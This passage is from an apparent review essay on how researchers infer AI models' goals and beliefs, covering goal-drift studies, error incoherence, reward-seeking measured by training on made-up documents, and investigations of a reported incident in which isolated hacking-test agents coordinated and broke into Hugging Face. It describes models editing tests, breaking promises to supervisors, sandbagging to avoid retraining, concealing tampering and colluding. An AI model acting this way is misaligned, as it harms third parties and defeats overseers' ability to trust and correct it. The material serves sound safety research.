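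The main score, drift, measures how much the share of available money a model puts into the right stocks falls under this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drift of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions. It fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one.

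This suggests that much of the drift came from vague instructions. A human manager who was supposed to maximise profits might also conclude that the fund had other goals if its own stakeholders kept sending emails about polluted groundwater.

Arike and colleagues' other experiment is more informative about adaptation. The model's main goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that end, then switch back once the fund reached a certain size. Most of the models drifted even with the stronger instructions, and they drifted more after a longer period of pursuing profit. They were more likely to keep the high-emission stocks they already owned than to buy new ones. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

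A model can keep pursuing a goal under pressure just by repeating its earlier actions, but it can't switch goals by doing so. Arike and colleagues suspected that drifting models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with one equally long message that repeated a single token, drift was mostly much lower. When they replaced the model's past actions with random text, drift rose with the number of examples. These results are only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and a model that copies random text gets the maximum drift score without adopting another goal.

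At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the models what their goal was. Models that drifted more were more likely to state a goal closer to the competing one, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. An observer could still predict such a model's trades quite well by describing it as having beliefs and a goal, but would have to update the goal partway through the run.

### Goal drift in newer models

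*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its drift score is essentially the share of the fund's money in the wrong stocks at a given time. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

The researchers then had each newer model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its goal over 30 steps, with instructions that still called for maximum profit. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-235B, an open model, mostly continued the drift. Models that reasoned first resisted it better, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often recognised the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and GPT-5-mini did so reliably only when the instructions explicitly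 said that the budget to invest included the stocks the fund already held. Some of what looks like drift may therefore be a misunderstanding about what to sell.

In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the original instructions to make the goal minimising emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. Nothing in the conversation announced the change, so a model that failed to switch may not have noticed it. The models almost always pursued one goal completely rather than a mixture of the two.

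Results also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues told the models to manage a hospital queue and put insured patients first, while patients died and administrators urged the models to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the instructions, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes more easily than in the stock market task. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. The models' failure to sell old stocks could therefore reflect either a weak goal or the difficulty of the task.

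A model may also abandon an assigned goal because it has another one. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a rule to follow throughout, while comments in the code argued for breaking it. One rule was to make payment software faster by skipping a repeated security check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in every run. When the rule instead required the check and the comments argued for speed, it did not drift in this way. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave up a rule against anonymising user data much more readily than a rule that required it. A third model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted the other way on privacy and began exporting personal data.

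Saebo and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a sign that the models hold some values more strongly than others. If so, drift from the instructions is evidence for a fairly stable goal, and an observer who knew that goal could predict which rules the agent would break. But the comments may not have been equally persuasive in both directions. One was a notice that auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law, which even an engineer with no special attachment to privacy might obey. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could first measure how strongly each comment changes a model's view of what its employer wants.

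### Consistent and random errors

Goal drift experiments look for movement towards a known rival goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked more generally whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They had models attempt the same task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

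Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For programming tasks, a failed test counted as an error of 1 and a passed test as 0. The table shows the resulting errors for three imaginary agents that each have to pass two tests.

| Chance of passing each test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
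|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer, and on programming tasks where they took more actions. Harder tasks usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. Long attempts were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but the trend on the hardest questions was noisy and in the opposite direction. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected from statistics, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo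 an action and try again.

The "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper's measure, error-incoherence, has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. As the last row of the table shows, an agent that nearly always succeeds can have very high error-incoherence, because it has almost no bias left. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has zero error-incoherence. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments on model size, larger models were either as coherent as smaller ones or more coherent.

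Members of the research team replied in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for safety. They defended the main conclusion, arguing that the link with longer tasks was very robust and that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link in the multiple-choice experiments could come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of plausible reasoning may support more of the possible answers than a short one can.

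Bias and variance don't correspond neatly to having or lacking a goal. Levine's pizza drone with the shifted map has the right goal, but it goes to the wrong house every time, so all of its error is bias. An archer whose arrows scatter around the bullseye is still aiming at it, though the error is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about an agent's reliability than about whether it has a goal. If a long task makes an agent's failures more random, attributing a wrong goal to it won't help us predict what will go wrong.

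### The layout of the prompt

Inconsistency can come from the layout of the prompt as well as from random differences between attempts. The most dramatic results are now mainly of historical interest. Sclar and colleagues found their large swing in accuracy in 2023 by changing details such as spacing, capital letters and the symbols between parts of a question given to a LLaMA-2 model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews similar findings from 2024, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for a larger model in the same family. Rewording questions could also change which of several models scored highest.

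According to the literature review in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it, and that no format was best for everything. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 answers from four models and found large differences between the models. Much of the variation in accuracy depended on whether the scoring software could read the answer, which agrees with Hua and colleagues' finding about rigid scoring.

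An unreadable answer is very weak evidence about a model's goals. A model that knows the capital of France but puts its answer in the wrong kind of brackets hasn't started pursuing a different goal. The adaptation criterion depends more on whether a change of layout alters what a model tries to bring about. We could test this by running Arike and colleagues' investment task with the same instructions in several layouts and comparing the trades.

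### New rooms and new tasks

Most of these experiments vary one environment in a few ways, while Ward's criterion requires a range of environments. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) ran a broader test. It gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, finding and playing checkmate in one move, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

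For each task, a model had five practice episodes, each in a different scene. It could keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice, so a model with fixed weights could learn from practice only through those files. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details, such as another melody or chess position, and started each one afresh from a copy of its files.

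GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at the piano, an abacus task or fitting parts onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its destination without knocking into packages. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

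This is good evidence of adaptation within particular tasks, since a memorised sequence of movements would fail in a room with a different layout. It is weaker evidence of adaptation to an unfamiliar kind of problem, because the models were trained on each task before the test. The failures with laundry probably reflect a lack of ability, because every model failed every time, but nobody has checked this by measuring the separate skills involved and applying Everitt and colleagues' formula.

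Performance also depends on the software. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the abilities of AI models, found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. In a separate test with physical robot arms, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for Sol and 75 for Fable 5.2, a much smaller spread than with the humanoid. A score for adaptation therefore measures the model together with its tools and the way it controls the robot.

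The scores don't show how firmly any of these systems holds its goal. The experimenters supplied a clear goal in every episode, and the robot had no competing goal. A model might succeed because it is committed to watering the plants, or because it is good at carrying out whatever instructions it reads. A test by Everitt and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed once it reached a certain height, and recorded whether the models gave up or started again. An experimenter could do the same with the robot by taking the part off the cart after the robot has fitted it and watching whether the robot puts it back.

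## Experiments that change what a model believes

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system to play it, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to play well, and an observer would naturally have said that it wanted the coin. But when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the system usually ran past it to the right-hand end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a famous example of a model that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

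Moving the coin ruled out the explanation that the system wanted the coin and knew where it was. But the system might have wanted to reach the right-hand end, or it might have wanted coins and wrongly believed that they are always on the right. The second explanation is far-fetched for a simple game-playing network. With a language model, it is often much harder to tell a strange goal from a false belief.

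### One action, many explanations

Suppose an ideal agent gives each possible state of the world $s$ a probability $P(s)$ and chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$. An observer who attributes different probabilities $P'(s)$ to the agent can explain the same choices just as well by changing the utilities to

$$u'(a,s) = u(a,s)\,\frac{P(s)}{P'(s)},$$

as long as none of the new probabilities is zero. Every action then has the same expected utility as before.

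Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and getting wet would lower her utility by 1. Ben thinks there is a 20% chance, but getting wet would lower his by 4. Without an umbrella, each expects to lose 0.8. If carrying one lowers utility by 0.2, both will take it, and we can't tell from this who minds the rain more. Then both see a forecast they trust, which gives a 10% chance of rain. Ana's expected loss falls to 0.1, so she leaves the umbrella at home. Ben's falls to 0.4, so he still takes it. Once we know what they believe, we can learn something about what they want from their choices, in this case that Ben minds getting wet more.

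*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that it is especially hard to infer a language model's beliefs from its behaviour. With an animal, we can usually assume that it wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out its beliefs from what it does. We have no such list of goals for language models, so we have to infer both their goals and their beliefs from the same behaviour. Their beliefs also change easily with the context.

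In an example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon, and requests a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave a wrong answer. Smith and colleagues think this more likely came from a conflict between refusing and following the instruction to reply with one letter than from an attempt to deceive the user. The model frequently went on to explain that the wrong answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which would defeat the purpose of a lie.

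Putting information in the prompt is the obvious way to control a model's beliefs, and it works for some purposes, but the model may treat the information as part of a story. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise, so they think its belief about itself had really changed. When they gave it more theatrical roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, it almost always dropped the role as soon as they told it to stop.

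A model may also detect that the prompt is a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, the prompt set a grader's preference against the users'. The model's decision to side with the users looked like concern for them, but it sided with them only because it expected graders to reward that choice.

### Training two copies on opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research wanted to measure *reward-seeking*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

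To avoid the problems with prompts, they changed the model's beliefs by training it on made-up documents. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two incompatible ways of doing something, neither of which is better. In the programming language Python, for instance, one can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
2. Describe an imaginary world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and somebody else prefers loops. The other party is either users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law.
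3. Have a language model turn this description into thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents. They cover only what each party prefers. If they also described AI models using comprehensions, the trained model might simply imitate them.
4. Train one copy of the model on these documents. Train a second copy on documents in which the two parties' preferences are swapped.
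5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any of this, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy shows feature $f$ after learning that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always uses comprehensions, or one that gives both parties equal weight, has a gap of zero. When averaging over several tasks, the researchers compare log-odds instead of percentages, because a behaviour that is already very common or very rare has little room to change in percentage terms.

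The experiments include a second party because a model might infer one party's preferences from another's. In early experiments with only one party, the researchers tested a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning that EU law favoured comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions. Someone looking only at its code could have concluded that it cared about EU law.

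The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to have known goals. These were three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version's training more than the method, since the original model already favoured the grader. They may be right, but the test was still only a partial success.

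### Results for o3 and gpt-oss-120b

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. These four came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's capabilities, and they had no safety training, so we can't infer from the results how the released version of o3 behaves.

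In the coding-style experiments, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the documents set against the grader. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but less certain on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

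The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
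|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by nearly 70 for the late checkpoint and by about 2 for the early one. In a transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code, and decided to make the promise and break it. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which a model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

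The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents, so those about a grader that rewards finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed it a great deal. This makes sense if the checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, as they usually do in programming.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks scored automatically by tests, and it had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the original model and 86 points for the version that cheated. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the cheating version seems to have learned something more general than how to edit them. Kimi K2.5, another open model, showed a smaller increase,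 from 2 to 15 points, after learning to cheat in the same way. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that the training had a weaker effect on this model.

### How the method tests both criteria

These experiments address a weakness in most of the evidence from choices and tasks. If the late checkpoint breaks a promise, we can say that it wants to please the grader and believes the grader rewards finished tasks, or that it has a habit of breaking promises. Both descriptions fit, and the second is simpler. But only the first predicts that the checkpoint will start keeping its promises after reading that the grader rewards honesty.

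As with the preference experiments, we can measure how much knowing a copy's belief helps us predict whether it will break its promise. Suppose half of the copies have each belief. Knowing which belief a copy has then improves the prediction by 0.50 bits for the late checkpoint, out of a maximum of 1, but by only 0.02 bits for the early one. So by the description criterion, descriptions that mention the grader's wishes are much more useful for the late checkpoint.

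The results are also evidence of adaptation. The late checkpoint changed its behaviour when it learned that its actions would have different consequences, as the causal definition of an agent requires. It had seen no examples of the new behaviour. However, nearly all the tasks involved writing short programs, so the evidence covers a narrow range of environments.

A model can be an agent and still show a small gap. A model firmly committed to keeping its promises would keep them whatever it believed the grader wanted, so its gap would be zero even though its goal was very stable. The method tests for only one particular goal, and only in comparison with the wishes of one other party. The early checkpoint doesn't look like a firmly honest model, because it broke its promise fairly often under both beliefs. We would need other experiments to find out whether a different goal explains its choices.

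### Whether the model believed the documents

The umbrella argument depends on Ana and Ben trusting the forecast. Smith and colleagues point out that training a model on documents doesn't guarantee that it believes them. We still have to check, using the same imperfect methods we would use for any other belief. They cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that such training sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. One of the coding styles in the o3 experiments concerned quotation marks, and it isn't very plausible that a company's leadership has a strict policy on them.

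Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state the new facts when asked directly but failed to use them in a programming task. They adjusted the training to make the facts easier to recall, but recall was still low on some tasks. So a small gap can mean either that a model doesn't care what the grader wants or that it didn't recall the facts. The original problem remains, because a weak desire and a weak belief produce the same behaviour.

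It also complicates the comparison between checkpoints. The late checkpoint might have a larger gap because it is better at absorbing documents, or because it reasons for longer and so has more chances to recall them. I think the small changes in the gaps between users, leadership and EU law are only weak evidence against this, because a model that cares about two parties about equally will have a gap close to zero however well it remembers their preferences. The researchers also examined several such explanations separately and concluded that none adequately accounts for the results. That is better evidence, and it seems more likely than not that reward-seeking did increase.

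Training on documents might also change more than the model's beliefs, and the researchers didn't broadly compare the trained and original models on unrelated tasks. Still, unwanted changes could explain the honesty results only if they differed between the two copies and were larger in the late checkpoint.

### Reward as a goal or as a means

Even if the late checkpoint believed everything in the documents, we wouldn't know why it tried to please the grader. It might value high scores for their own sake, or it might seek them to protect something else it values, for example because it expects developers to change a model that scores low. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, and their experiment can't distinguish between them.

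The difference would matter once the grader's scores could no longer change the model. A model that wants high scores for their own sake would presumably keep seeking them. A model that wants them only to avoid being changed would no longer have a reason to, and might start to pursue its other goal. This could in principle be tested by training a model on documents in which graders' scores no longer affect anything. But the more elaborate the imaginary world becomes, the harder it is to be sure the model believes in it. The researchers also worry that more capable models will notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

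### Why training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They introduce *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

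A simple example shows why this is plausible. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. If all of them use one game, a trick that works only in that game can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 games, a trick specific to one game can be reinforced only ten times, while the strategy of working out what the grader checks can be reinforced in every game. That strategy could therefore become dominant even if it started out much rarer. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed to take over, but it always did so given enough variety.

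Many harmless skills, such as arithmetic and careful reading, are also useful in many environments, so varied training should favour them. If graders always rewarded exactly what developers wanted, a model that sincerely tried to do what developers wanted would score as well as a reward-seeker. Reward-seeking has an advantage mainly where the grader makes mistakes, as when a program passes tests by tampering with them.

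More varied training may not solve the problem. In CoinRun, if the coin had been in a different place in every level, running right would often have failed, and the system would probably have learned to go for the coin. But developers can't expose reward-seeking in the same way, because doing whatever the grader rewards scores well wherever there is a grader. If this is right, varied training could make models more like agents by the adaptation criterion, while their behaviour is organised around a goal that nobody intended.

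So far the evidence that reward-seeking grows over a normal training run comes mainly from o3, and that experiment compared different amounts of training, not how varied the training was. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, or perhaps the documents didn't change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, since they needed many attempts to make the method work on their own models.

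## Reports that infer motives from what deployed agents did

Changing a model's beliefs by training takes weeks of preparation, which nobody has done when a deployed agent does something alarming. Aditya and Gerson (2026), in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine that an AI company catches its coding agent putting a bug in the software that monitors the agent. The agent may be scheming or may have made a mistake, and the company would need to respond differently in each case.

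An investigator starts from the agent's recorded actions and, if the company saved it, its chain of thought, and uses them to identify several motives that would explain what the agent did. The next step is to work out what each motive predicts if some detail of the situation changes, then change that detail and run the agent again. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a paper on this approach, uses the chain of thought to suggest hypotheses but doesn't rely on it to confirm them. Because nobody has direct access to the true reason for an action, the paper looks for agreement between independent experiments.

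Running the agent again is what makes this a test, because after the fact we can find a motive to fit almost any action.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

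Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. In OpenAI's early account, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes it, the agents wanted the answers.

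Their case depends largely on what the agents already had and what they believed:

1. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string, called a flag, as proof that it had broken into a target program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in.
2. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way.
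3. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little hope of finding a legitimate solution to steal.
4. To fool the scorer, they needed to know how it worked, and they hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show them.

The belief about the scorer was false. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. An observer who knew this and assumed only that the agents wanted to pass would have expected them to submit and stop. This is good evidence for the description criterion, because we need the agents' false belief to explain why they carried on for days and to predict the attack.

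The investigators also had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. The model tagged every motive it found, and most agents got several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
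| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two tags, so the table alone hardly shows which motive mattered more. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. This split is also uncertain, because an agent might want records of other attempts in order to learn about the scorer.

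### How sure the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues wrote only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive, and they had no time to check the tags in detail. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although about 5% of the attackers were copies of that model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Some of the agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test.

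The most serious gap in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* is that the investigators couldn't run the agents again. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. In the online comments, one reader objected to the lack of experiments and to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to look at more data. Those visits gave them a nearly complete set of transcripts, but they still couldn't test what the main model would have done in other circumstances.

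A useful experiment would be to tell some copies of the agent, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If they want to learn about the scorer only in order to pass, they should submit their flags and not attack Hugging Face. If they attack anyway, curiosity or a habit of hacking becomes a better explanation. Contrastive-belief training could serve the same purpose for agents that don't trust the prompt.

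The logs contain a rough substitute for this experiment. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if the attack was only a means to an end. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. Activity also fell as the attack turned up nothing useful about the scorer, but by then a large share of the agents had suddenly stopped running. The investigators couldn't determine why.

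The investigators had better evidence against one innocent explanation, that the agents thought the attack was allowed. The instructions clearly limited each agent to one way of breaking into its target. In a sample of transcripts, agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and the investigators found no agent that took the attack to be part of the task. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

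### Each agent's motive or the group's

The agents wrote about themselves as a "collective", and some risked their own tasks for it. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail. When it tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A then appears to have decided to go ahead.

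This is easier to predict if the group had a goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer than if each agent wanted only to pass its own task. A group goal also explains how projects outlasted the agents that began them. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then organised the work of hundreds of others.

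But a group goal doesn't predict the agents' hesitations. Agent 49903 devised an experiment to reveal how the scorer worked, and other agents tried it. When 49903 was about to finish, it considered running a more ambitious version itself. It put the chance of any benefit below 5% and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting. Several of the agents that did make sacrifices reasoned that they had little left to lose. This looks like individuals weighing their own success against the good of others.

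The group was also less organised than its vocabulary suggests. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Since nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar tasks and the same false belief, we would expect them to want similar things even if they had never communicated. I think the group's goal is mostly a convenient summary of what its members wanted, at least if we count each run of the model as an agent.

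It is less clear why they helped each other. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An experimenter could test this by changing who makes the request. Aditya and Gerson ran a similar test on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by changing who had written a note. The note admitted that someone had tampered with a test to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, and after finding it, R1 had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when an earlier instance of itself had written the note, and in 7.4% when a whistleblowing developer had. Its reasoning often included the argument that it was the same model as the earlier instance and should act consistently.

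### A low score that looked like self-preservation

Aditya and Gerson also investigated why models sometimes fail a test on purpose. They gave models an easy arithmetic test and a file about the consequences. According to the file, a model that scored above 50% would not be deployed and would instead be trained to forget arithmetic. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. When the penalty was for low scores instead, the rate was about 1%, so the questions weren't too hard.

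The models may have been trying to do what they thought the user wanted, rather than protecting themselves. According to the prompt, the user wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and according to the file, only a model that scored 50% or less could be. In its chain of thought, R1 often went back and forth over whether the user was asking it to fail.

These explanations predict different results if the user's wishes become clear while the threat remains. Aditya and Gerson made those wishes clear in two ways. In one version, they removed the sentence about deployment, marked the threat as a note for developers, and made the file longer. In the other, they moved the threat to a list of past changes, where they wrote that the policy still applied but that the model wasn't supposed to see it. The rate fell to 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3 once the user's wishes were clear.

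For R1, the chain of thought and the experiments support the same conclusion. Aditya and Gerson were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full chain of thought.

A researcher who worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, objected online that confusion doesn't explain everything o3 does. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score would prevent its deployment or lead to the loss of some of its abilities, but not when a high score had various other consequences. If o3 were just confused about what the user wanted, the other consequences should have confused it too. o3 also needed a lot of explicit instruction before it stopped underperforming. The earlier study claimed only that a wish to avoid losing abilities or being kept from deployment was part of the explanation.

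The reply in defense of Aditya and Gerson's study was that a confused model might produce the same results. More explicit instructions would gradually clear up confusion, just as they would gradually outweigh a wish to be deployed. A threat about deployment might also confuse the model because it conflicts with a request to find out whether the model can be deployed, whereas a threat to fire the developers doesn't. Comparing the threats under a request that doesn't mention deployment could separate the two explanations. The objector answered that o3 had also underperformed under requests that didn't mention deployment, which is some evidence against confusion.

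The two sets of results may be compatible. Suppose o3 underperforms only if it both wants to avoid the consequence and has instructions unclear enough to give it an excuse. Removing either condition would then bring the rate to zero. Similarly, a child who takes a biscuit only when nobody has mentioned a rule will stop when told not to, but may still want the biscuit. So the fall to zero shows that o3 needed the ambiguity in that setting, but not that ambiguity was its only reason. In the same exchange, the study's team said it regretted how strongly it had worded its conclusion about o3.

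### How far to trust stated reasons

The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasons for their actions. Another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments suggests some caution about relying on such reasons. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and found that the company's main client was using the company's product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email.

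When the model had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time, the law 97% of the time and ethics 84% of the time. But removing the ethical problem cut the rate of warnings to 35%, while assuring the model that investors faced no risk cut it only to 54%. The reason the model gave most often was not the one that most affected how often it warned. Similarly, the 97 tags for interest in the scorer could be accurate even if this interest did not cause most of the agents to join.

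Experiments can also miss motives. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden at first lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested each factor only once might have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

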